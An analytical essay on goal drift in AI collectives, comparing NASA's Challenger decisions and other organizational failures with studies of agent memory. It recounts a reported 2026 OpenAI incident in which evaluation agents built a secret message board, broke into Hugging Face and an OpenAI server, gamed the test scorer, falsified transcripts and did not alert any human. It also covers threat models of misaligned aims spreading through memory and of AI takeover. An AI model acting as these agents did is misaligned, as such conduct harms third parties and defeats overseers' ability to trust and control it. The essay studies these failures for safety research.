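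In a hypothetical example, a rule requires a water test every 24 hours, and each reviewer allows an interval 10 percent longer than the longest one that has already turned out well. After ten such decisions the interval is about 62 hours, and after twenty it is about 161, or nearly a week. A reviewer who applied the same 10 percent tolerance to the original rule would never allow more than 26.4 hours.

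NASA kept so many documents, including its reasons each time it accepted the risk, that Vaughan could reconstruct the Challenger decision, so missing records do not explain it. Those reasons contributed to the decision because each became a precedent for the next review. The files also contained a warning that nobody had identified. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that, the night before the launch, managers and engineers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. Data from all the flights showed ring damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

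Vaughan's account probably doesn't cover everything. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his superiors in writing that a failed joint could cost lives, so some people still did not see the damage as normal. The commission put more weight on NASA's pressure on Thiokol and on warnings that never reached senior managers.

Unlike Thiokol, an AI collective would not worry about losing a customer. But it would still get results that its founding instructions did not foresee, and its reviewers would still look up how earlier instances handled similar cases.

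### When practice leaves the written rules

NASA gave written approval for its departures from the design, but people can also depart from a rule without changing it or telling anyone. Scott Snook, an army officer, studied such a case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In April 1994, two American fighters shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard.

The rules barred other aircraft from entering the no-fly zone until fighters had searched it. The helicopter crews had long been flying in earlier because their missions changed often and waiting was impractical. They also kept the same radio identification code inside the zone, where they should have switched to another. These habits caused no trouble for a long time. The fighter pilots did not know about them, and that morning they believed they were the first to enter.

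Snook called this practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. It does little harm while groups work apart but becomes dangerous when they suddenly depend on one another, because each group knows how its own practice has changed and assumes that the others still follow the rules. A perfectly preserved rulebook made this worse by making the pilots confident in a false idea of what the helicopters would do.

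In an AI collective, district instances might all start shutting down pumps without waiting for confirmation, because the confirmation had always come. A new instance at the power station would read the procedure and assume that the district instances still waited. The logs would show that they no longer did, but the new instance would have no reason to check.

### A list that never existed

A shared record can also contain things that never happened. In the AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, agents built on models from different companies share goals, a group chat and files. In 2025, while four of them were organizing an event, an agent running OpenAI's o3 referred to a 93-person contact list that it had made up.

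According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, the o3 agent then told a Claude agent to look up the list. The Claude agent took this as an instruction to create a file with that name, and created an empty one. All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the contacts. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that they lost more than eight hours and attributes this to their readiness to agree with one another. The same review found newer models more reliable, so this mistake may become rare. But the empty file probably made the claim harder to doubt, because an agent that searched for the list would have found something with the right name.

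### Exact copies and changing meanings

A computer can copy a mission statement exactly, yet the statement can still come to mean something else. The clause of the US Constitution that lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States" has kept the same wording since the 1780s. In 1895 the Supreme Court held that the clause did not cover manufacturing, but in 1942 it held that the clause covered wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm. The judges had the exact text and the earlier decisions both times. Lawyers still disagree over whether the change was a distortion or a sensible adaptation to a national economy.

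AI instances would often work from summaries of the founding text because they are shorter, but summaries are also less exact. Suppose the founding instructions tell a collective to keep water safe and reliable, and to put safety first if the two conflict. One summary might shorten this to "keep water safe and reliable", and a later summary of the maintenance plan might mention only reliability. The shared record would still contain the original instructions, but instances would rarely read them.

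In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes a real example from the AI Village. Its agents save notes after every 40 actions and condense their memory file when it gets too long, so their records tend to keep conclusions and lose doubts. During a project on global poverty, the charity Heifer International sent the agents a polite and probably automated rejection of a tool they had built. The agents recorded the rejection as a sign that the tool was useful. By the end they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

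Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured how much damage repeated summarizing can do. They took 19 visual puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory, and had it write general lessons from the correct solutions. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all of them at once, but when it revised the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6 percent after ten rounds. The solutions were correct throughout, so the errors came from the rewriting. Some lessons had lost the conditions under which they applied, and others mixed up puzzles that only looked alike.

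The same problem appeared in agents that could inspect, revise and delete their own memories. The table shows their accuracy on such puzzles in percent.

| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Memory helped all four models at first and then helped less, though Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with it than without. In other tests, agents that kept the raw records of past attempts generally did about as well as, or better than, agents that kept lessons drawn from them. These tests measured skill, and nobody has run the same experiment on a summary of an organization's aims, where mistakes would be harder to score.

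A summary can also repeat a claim correctly but drop its source. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one version of each pair, the user stated something, such as a home address. In the other, the same statement came from a source without the authority to settle the matter, such as a third party's report. Seven AI models then turned the conversations into memories, each using seven methods. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and method, some unauthorized claims ended up looking authorized. Most unauthorized claims were never saved, but about two-thirds of those that were saved lost the limits on their use.

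When Zhan and colleagues gave later agents memories without sources, the agents could not recover the missing information. They acted on the claim in 50.3 percent of the cases where they should not have and 49.4 percent of the cases where they should have. A ruling collective could similarly come to mistake a concession to a rival for settled policy.

### What accumulated memory does to conduct

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether memory changes what an agent refuses to do as well as what it knows. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies that had helped. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4 percent of these requests without the strategies and 54.4 percent with them, though its weights had not changed. The comparison doesn't show whether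 particular strategies caused the drop or whether any long text about finishing programming jobs would have had the same effect.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on the same ten queries after every ten rounds. Its conduct was stable until about round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, the agent had just granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred that refunds bring good ratings, which is superstitious learning from a single case. The size of the decline is uncertain because there were only ten queries, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

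Any such test has to separate the effect of memory from the effect of harder tasks. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested email agents on the real mailbox of an employee of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An agent with memory made more mistakes, such as revealing private information, as the months went by, but so did an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

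Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested the effect of memory by asking an agent the same 40 questions as its memory grew. They simulated a medical office and a university registrar's office, each with about 4,000 routine exchanges, and froze the agent's memory after every 200 exchanges to ask the questions. They counted only violations that an agent without memory did not commit. The violation rate rose to between 30 and 50 percent with memory systems that searched far back, but stayed between 10 and 20 percent with a system that used only recent exchanges. The increase mostly remained when the exchanges were shuffled, so it came mainly from the amount of stored material.

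Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that help software developers and had earlier saved a note describing a risky procedure. The more routine, harmless work the researchers added to an agent's memory, the more often it followed the note and exposed passwords. The rate rose in all seven combinations of model and software, with the smallest rise for Claude Opus 4.6. No agent pointed out the problem. The researchers think routine work involving passwords made such access seem normal, which is close to Vaughan's explanation. The test questions were chosen because they had caused trouble before, so the rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in practice.

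Models seem to differ in how much they defer to a shared record, and some newer ones may defer less. In a small experiment reported in *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) filled a memory with answers that a biased grader had favored for their length. An older DeepSeek model that read them began to write longer answers too, but a newer DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not.

### Could values spread through memory?

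*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published in 2025 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes how a bad aim might spread in the same way as the particular habits involving refunds and passwords. Redwood presented this as a threat model, an account of how harm could come about, and called the risk speculative because nobody had yet seen a clear case.

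In Redwood's example, an AI occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually makes only small changes in its current work, such as replacing filler text with something more pleasant, but sometimes an instance leaves a note in the shared memory asking later instances to care about how AIs are treated. Some of them agree and add their own notes. A rare attitude could become common this way, and eventually strong enough to motivate instances to take power from the developer.

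Redwood argues that aims concerned with long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because an instance with such an aim has a reason to pass it on, unlike one whose only aim is to finish today's task. Tests before release could miss the danger, since the aim would be rare at that point and might spread only after a long chain of notes that testers could not reproduce.

The argument holds only if instances sometimes form such an aim and their successors accept it. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026), later agents sometimes acted on a harmful aim that an earlier agent had left in memory. But the researchers had written the earlier agent's instructions to produce such an aim, either by stating it or by describing values that could lead to it. We don't yet know whether instances would form one unprompted, and often enough to matter. If they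 did, and the collective were in control, there would be no developer to reset its memory.

### Would a more thorough search solve this?

An AI collective could search, compare and audit its records far more thoroughly than people can. In the Challenger case, an instance could have compared O-ring damage with temperature for every flight in a few seconds. It could also compare each exception with both the original rule and the last exception, which would have stopped the water tests at 26.4 hours. Nobody at NASA had time to reread every review before each launch, but a collective could assign a thousand instances to do it.

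Some of the experiments support this. When Zhan and colleagues had a model label each memory with the authority of its source, unauthorized actions in an end-to-end test fell from 16.9 percent to zero, and the agents completed as much legitimate work as before. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checked what an agent had retrieved before the agent answered. It caught about 97 percent of the violations, though its scores imply that roughly half its warnings were false alarms. When Shao's coding agent was told to treat memories as references and decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4 percent.

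In *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, Zhu (2026) proposes building such checks into an AI organization. Agents could not edit or delete entries in its central log, and a lesson would enter the shared knowledge only after a separate reviewer approved it. Zhu has built a prototype but not yet tested it on a large scale. The log would preserve the evidence, but review may not be enough to protect the lessons, since NASA's lessons were reviewed too.

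A search also requires someone to ask the right question. The Village's agents can search their whole history but, according to Kozobarich, seldom do. They write guides that no newcomer reads, then learn the same lessons again. A collective could order regular audits, but it would have to decide what to compare. Comparing ring damage with temperature, for example, seems obvious now because we know what destroyed the shuttle.

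Redwood suggests asking the AI itself to look for spreading aims, but warns that an instance that finds such an aim convincing may not report it. A monitor without access to the memory would avoid this, but would miss problems that only make sense in context. Some encouraging evidence comes from a Google DeepMind experiment, described in the newsletter Import AI (2026), in which 100 agents worked on open problems. A way of cheating spread through a shared library, and other agents later challenged it without outside intervention.

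But even a correct objection can enter the record in a distorted form. The Village's agents once spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When humans told them so, the agents took this as an attempt to deceive them and cited logs that proved only that they had searched. One of the agents later wrote a history of the Village that presented the episode as the moment when the agents chose to trust their shared experience over official statements.

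## What did OpenAI's agents do when they shared a message board in 2026?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart made a message board for themselves, whereas the AI Village's agents shared their records by design. The OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had given these agents managers or common procedures, so their behavior is some of the best evidence on how current models organize themselves.

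The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test with some of its usual safeguards switched off. About 95 percent of the agents in the incident ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

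Many of the tasks were impossible because the weakness could not yield the flag. ExploitGym's developers put the share at 30 to 40 percent. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

### What the investigators could see

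OpenAI invited two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They took no payment, and they write that the report notes any other removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgment calls.

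The investigators had the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which together covered just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests, but skillful falsification would have been harder to find.

The investigators could not have read all this in six days, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and the investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents lied. The message count is fairly reliable because it came mostly from simple text searches. The figure of 700 attackers and most of the findings about motives deserve more caution because they came from Sol's classifications.

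### Roles that nobody assigned

The agent that founded the main board had spent hours on a task that it came to consider impossible. Late on July 8 it left a message asking for ideas, and within a few hours over 50 agents were posting. About ten hours after that message, an agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the board's main coordinator.

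The founder gave up its position in a few messages, though Michels would have expected it to hold on. This fits the earlier argument that a copy has little reason to keep a position if its successor will pursue the same aim. But this founder was running out of budget, so it had little to lose by handing over.

The new coordinator sent hundreds of assignments. By a rough estimate, these made up 20 percent of all assignments on the board at first and 5 percent by July 11. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

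Its authority was limited, as it showed little interest in Hugging Face at first and other agents directed most of the attack. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours, most of them apparently without being ordered to. Only 25 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour gave an assignment or a division of labor among their reasons.

The agents also developed rules for sharing things. An agent could claim ownership of a file, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was silent. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked up what a colleague had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the agent. Within days, the agents were consulting precedents,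 as NASA's reviewers did.

Some of the rules soon stopped serving their purpose. One agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when no veto came. On July 13, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. At least one then acted on a signed message without checking the signature. These agents may simply have been in a hurry, unlike Merton's officials, who kept to empty formalities out of attachment.

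### Sharing and sacrifice

Most agents shared their discoveries freely, even when doing so didn't help with their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades and didn't notice agents using others' work without contributing their own.

Some agents went further and ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One early volunteer announced a risky experiment and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents expressed growing concern, then warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

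Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote the essay on automated firms, compares the volunteers to soldiers who draw enemy fire so their comrades can locate the guns. But many volunteers had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag by illegitimate means and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. One agent, which still had a very large budget, reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

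Other agents found it harder to go through with these experiments. One promised to take part and then tried to delay the experiment for two hours. Another agent told it that the result would save hundreds and asked it to keep its promise, and the first agent seems to have given in. By contrast, the agent that had first proposed one of the experiments removed its version minutes before it finished, because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

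People who take risks for colleagues can hope for gratitude, but these agents expected to stop running before the results came in. They may have thought they were following instructions. One volunteer reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers.

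### Objections that stopped a tactic

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined in, some only briefly.

A few agents refused to take part in the attack. OpenAI quotes reasoning in which they called it unethical, and reports that some even took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent decided not to shut down Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

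The clearest successful objection concerned an email. An agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent complied. The agent that cast the veto appears to be the same one that had found and shared the Hugging Face credentials, so it apparently objected to deceiving a person while taking part in a break-in.

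Agents dropped other objections under slight pressure. One agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and carried on.

No agent told a human what was happening, though Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the responsible authority.

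An agent on the board that disapproved could leave, unlike the objectors in Shen and colleagues' teams. Agents with identical weights did not all react alike, which weakens the earlier argument that departures would hardly filter out dissent among copies. The agents that left stopped posting, so new arrivals would mostly have read messages from those that had stayed.

### Did the means become an end?

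Within hours of the board's founding, the agents could produce the flag for any task, so stealing the answers does not explain their attack on Hugging Face. They had been told in their instructions that a flag would count only if they got it through the specified weakness, and they had read a paper on ExploitGym that described a check for this. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. Instead, they spent days trying to get around the check they had read about.

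Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents joined the attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Sol classified the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that this was the main motive of about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

The test was meant to measure hacking skill, but the agents pursued a passing score instead. This was goal displacement, but the message board didn't cause it. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced it. The agents were already disposed to cheat when the test began, as GPT-5.6 Sol was in METR's earlier tests.

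The agents' goals may also have shifted while they used the board. At first they wanted access to other systems because it might help them pass, but some began to collect access without a clear idea of how it would help. Sol classified 66 of the 100 agents as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials among their reasons, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or strengthen the group. One agent wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

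If access had become an end in itself, the agents should have kept seeking it after it stopped being useful. There is little evidence on whether they did. The main coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no link to the programs they were supposed to hack, so it probably still treated access as a means to an end. We can't tell what most of the others would have done, because a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12.

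Telling some of the agents that they had already passed would have helped show whether they were pursuing only a passing score or had come to value access. Agents pursuing only the score would probably have submitted their flags and stopped, while the others would probably have continued. The reward-seeking that the agents learned in training explains most of what they did, but it explains the volunteers less well, because they gave up their own chance of passing so that others might pass.

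### A change within one week

Evaluation doesn't change a model's weights, so new training didn't cause any of the changes on the board between July 8 and July 13. At first, most messages were about valid solutions to the tasks, although the agents weren't supposed to help one another. By July 10, most were about ways to fool the scorer. By the afternoon of July 11, an estimated 60 percent of messages and files related to the attack.

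This roughly meets the three conditions for drift set out at the start. There is a baseline, the later priority is visible in the messages, and OpenAI would certainly have rejected the change. The baseline is doubtful, however, because many of the first agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they came across the board. The membership also changed when OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11, and agents with solvable tasks may have finished and left. Agents with impossible tasks would then have made up a growing share of the board, even if no agent's priorities had changed.

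The agents' instructions and surroundings also strongly affected their behavior. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. A collective with the same weights but different founding instructions might therefore have behaved very differently.

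The agents in these events had narrow tasks, ran for days at most, and governed nobody. Patel quotes Cotra, one of the investigators, as writing that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is a judgment about how close such agents are to taking control. The incident provides much less evidence about what they would do with that control, since their shared aim was to pass a test that would soon be over.

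### Did later groups inherit the board or reinvent it?

Patel divides the events into three secret "civilizations", each beginning after the one before it collapsed. Some readers objected that programs don't form civilizations. He replied that he saw no value in avoiding words such as "intention" and "collaboration" when the behavior makes no sense without them. His chronology raises the more useful question of why agents might return to an old practice. They might have read what earlier agents wrote, training might have changed their weights, or similar models might keep having the same idea.

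The earliest group formed during training. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it, and by the next day others had started finding such notes. The agents' traffic grew until, on July 4, it crashed the server they were using. OpenAI's staff had noticed the messages in late May and again in late June, but the leaders who dealt with the crash did not realize what the messages meant. OpenAI switched to a fresh server on July 6, which erased the board.

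The group that attacked Hugging Face started two days later and had no old messages to read. The agent that founded its main board worked out by trial and error that it could leave messages for others. It did not know that other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, so agents invented the practice at least twice in one day. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently before others copied the idea. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

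However, these agents may have learned something from the May group through their weights. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI trained the research model while the earlier board existed. Unauthorized communication also became more common over a training run that contributed to this model. OpenAI believes the behavior began when agents generalized from exercises in which they were allowed to work together. Patel adds that training reinforced use of the board because it helped agents score higher. This is plausible, but the increase in unauthorized communication alone doesn't prove it.

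Patel's account of the change from the second group to the third is less accurate. Most of the Hugging Face group's agents did stop on July 12, for reasons nobody has established, but others continued and their board stayed in place. He also says the third group ran on a newer model, but OpenAI links that model to a separate evaluation run on July 19 and attributes a July 13 attack on its own server to the older research model. The later activity therefore seems to have involved both models, without a clear division between the groups.

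On July 19, agents running on the newer model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI server. The newer model belonged to the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, but had gone through different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior. Wijk and colleagues also saw that a later set of agents had rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages, but this happened outside the dates they were investigating.

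| | From the May group to the Hugging Face group | From the Hugging Face group to later agents |
|---|---|---|
| Did the records survive? | No, OpenAI erased them | Yes |
| Did the weights change? | Probably, because training took place while the first board existed | Yes, for the agents on the newer model |
| What continued? | The practice of building a board | Signed messages and material that gave access to a server |

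Boards kept appearing because the agents shared a disposition to create them, which training had probably strengthened. The signed messages and leftover material spread through records, which is closer to what sociologists mean by culture. Erasing the record could not remove a practice the weights produced by default, but it did remove what the agents had written down, so the Hugging Face group had to work out for itself how to communicate.

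We can't tell from these events how much of the disposition came from training with access to the first board. To find out, researchers would have to put the research model and a version that never had access to a board in the same setting, with no messages to find, and compare them. Outsiders can't do this because OpenAI has deactivated the research model and locked away its weights.

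## How far can findings about human organizations be carried over to copied AI systems?

OpenAI's agents had coordinators, property rules and precedents within a week, much as a new human organization might. But they may have set these up for different reasons, for instance because models learn from human writing, which is full of committees and vetoes. The rest of their development may therefore not follow that of human organizations.

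So far, a cause of drift in human organizations has counted as applying to an AI collective if the collective has the parts that the cause depends on. Some researchers might find this test too strict because they think every group with a goal faces the same problems. Others might find it too lenient because software, unlike people, can be copied exactly and restored to an earlier state.

### Shared problems and shared causes

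*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that findings about human organizations can carry over to AI systems. It says organization science has identified problems that any group pursuing a goal must solve, such as dividing up work, whether its members are people or programs. It reports that the failures in an existing catalog, drawn from 1,642 runs of multi-agent AI systems, fit almost perfectly under these problems. It makes a weaker claim about the solutions, which it says researchers still have to discover for each kind of agent.

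The catalog appears to come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts read about 150 transcripts of AI teams working on programming and mathematics, and identified 14 kinds of failure, such as repeating a step or ignoring another agent's input. An AI model then labeled most of the full collection of transcripts. Faults in system design made up 44 percent of the failures, problems between agents 32 percent, and poor checking of results the rest.

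Putting human and AI failures under the same headings doesn't show that they have the same causes. In one run that Cemri and colleagues studied, a supervising agent told a phone agent to log in to an app with an email address. The phone agent found documentation asking for a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and reported only that the login had failed. The researchers labeled this "information withholding". If an employee did the same, we might suspect that he was afraid of his boss. The phone agent had nothing to fear and may not have connected the documentation with the error. A firm might respond by protecting employees who bring bad news, but that wouldn't fix the phone agent's failure.

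Broad headings such as dividing the work or sharing information also fit almost any failure of teamwork. And some of these systems imitate companies on purpose. ChatDev, which writes software, has an agent that plays the chief executive and another that plays the chief product officer. In some runs the product officer ended a discussion without the chief executive's consent, a failure that could hardly occur in a system without job titles.

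In that case, giving the chief executive the last word raised the rate of successful tasks by 9.4 percent, and a human firm might have tried the same remedy. This is better evidence that findings about human organizations carry over than the sorting of failures under headings, because a remedy, unlike a heading, has to act on the cause of a failure or at least get around it.

The labels are also uncertain. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labeled 536 failures, and a fourth then chose the final label for each. All three fully agreed with the final label in only 187 cases, though this was a strict standard because a label had to name where the failure occurred as well as its kind.

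Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, tested how much an outcome reveals about its cause. In Han's teams, one agent made a decision by combining reports from other agents. One rule told the team to discard unverified reports and to count two copies of the same story only once. Han replayed each run up to the point where the rule applied, then continued it with the rule intact and with the rule broken. The team still gave the right answer in 43 of the 72 runs with a broken rule. In one of those 43, the combining agent had noticed the duplicate. A list of failed runs would miss such faults. This matters for drift because an organization can also lose a safeguard long before anything goes wrong.

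The case for transfer is stronger for an old finding about committees, which is that they often choose wrongly when the facts favoring the right choice are split among their members. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents running on the same model had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents knew favored the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these facts favored the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups running on the other models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time.

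Human committees make the same mistake, partly for a reason that doesn't involve human feelings. Suppose each of four members has an even chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact that all four know will come up 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a fact that only one knows. This requires only divided information and a limited discussion, and a group of copies has both. Another explanation, that junior members are afraid to contradict senior ones, depends on members having careers. The experiment shows that the mistake can occur without careers, but not which explanation accounts for more of the human failure. Mythos 5's result suggests that better models may largely overcome the problem.

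### Where people and agents differ

In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) also want engineers to draw on organization science, but only after adapting it to agents. They point out that managers set a firm's goals, while users or providers set an agent system's goals. Employees work for contracts and rewards, whereas agents have a reward function chosen by a designer. Agents have no bodies, and they develop without real human experience or the evolution that shaped human social behavior. They can also share a long-term memory, which has no exact equivalent in human organizations.

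Given these differences, some findings about human organizations carry over to copied AI systems better than others. Michels's argument about salaries carries over less well because it depends on officials who must support themselves and their families. Vaughan's account of NASA carries over better because it depends mainly on people keeping a file of precedents and routinely consulting it, which shared memory makes easier.

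Xian and colleagues think organizational ideas suit small groups of agents with a clear power structure that someone has designed for a particular use. But a collective that governed a country would have no user to set its goals and no provider or regulator to oversee it. The support for applying findings about human organizations is therefore most direct for the small, designed groups, which are the AI systems that worry us least.

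### What copying removes

The case against carrying these findings over is that many familiar causes of change in human institutions would disappear. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI able to do any task as well and as cheaply as a person would make possible institutions stable enough to pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years. They do not claim that this is likely.

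Governments have fallen or changed course because of invasion, rebellion, the death of leaders, and new technologies that favored new values. A world government staffed by loyal AI systems would have no foreign enemies and no generals who might change sides, and its staff would not grow old. It is unclear how much stability the lack of aging would add. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which indicates that without aging the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

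Computers can also correct errors in what they store. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of a file, and each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of getting a particular digit wrong. The majority will be wrong only if at least three copies are wrong, which happens about once in 100,000 times. Adding more copies quickly makes this rarer. An institution can also restart an AI system from a state saved before it had any of the experiences that might have changed it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using such restored systems to supervise more experienced ones.

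These differences from human organizations protect an AI system's goals against damage and forgetting better than against changes caused by learning. Finnveden and colleagues concede that error correction guarantees only that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. It does not prevent changes that come from processing new information correctly. An AI system has to learn about the world and adjust its methods, and this learning may shift its goals if they are not cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking. Its goals also refer to concepts whose meaning may change, as the meaning of "commerce" did while the Constitution's text stayed the same.

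In a collective with fixed weights, this kind of change would happen in the shared memory. Resetting every instance each morning would not prevent it unless the collective also reset that memory, which would erase what it had learned.

Finnveden and colleagues still think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to. But its wish to do so can also weaken. A collective that had come to see skipping a safety check as normal would have no reason to find out when it stopped doing the check.

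They also leave aside whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. They assume that people first learn how to give AI systems the intended goals and have time to test the results. A collective that seized power might have had neither this knowledge nor the time for testing. It would need less of the knowledge if it only copied itself, because an exact copy has the same dispositions whether or not anyone understands them, but it would also copy any flaws it had when it took over.

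### A race between drift and permanence

Goals may drift for a long time and still eventually settle. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik compares this to a golf ball that rolls around a course until it happens to fall into a hole. A civilization that finds a reliable way to preserve its goals will tend to keep using it, because those goals give it no reason to stop. Drift does not sustain itself in this way, so goals may eventually become permanent unless something disrupts their preservation.

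A collective's aims may change a lot before they become stable. Suppose that each year a collective has a 4 percent chance of making its current aim permanent and a 1 percent chance of losing its original aim. The original aim then has about an 80 percent chance of becoming permanent before it is lost. If we swap the two figures, that chance falls to about 20 percent. Some aim becomes permanent in both cases, so we could prove that a collective's aims will eventually be stable and still know little about which aims they will be.

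Tomasik leans towards thinking that preserving goals is hard. It might be feasible for a single system with a precisely stated goal. But a society of many interacting agents may have no stated goal, only priorities that emerge from what its members do, and nobody can preserve those by protecting a file. He adds that a computer's goals are far easier to edit than a person's, so AI might speed up drift unless someone works hard to prevent it. For example, a collective's coordinators could replace an instruction in every instance within a minute, whereas a human government needs years to change the habits of its civil service.

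### Why a thousand copies may count as two

Finnveden and colleagues propose that an institution could remove random drift by asking many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds for independent judgments and following the majority. The different backgrounds matter because copies may not judge independently.

Suppose *n* instances estimate the same quantity, such as how much water a town will need. Each estimate has an error that is zero on average and has variance *s*², which measures how large the errors typically are. The correlation *r* between any two instances' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. To find the variance of the average error, we add up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, which are each *rs*², and divide by *n*²:

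variance of the average error = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] ÷ *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but *r* stays the same. The last column of the table shows how many fully independent judges would do as well as 1,000 copies.

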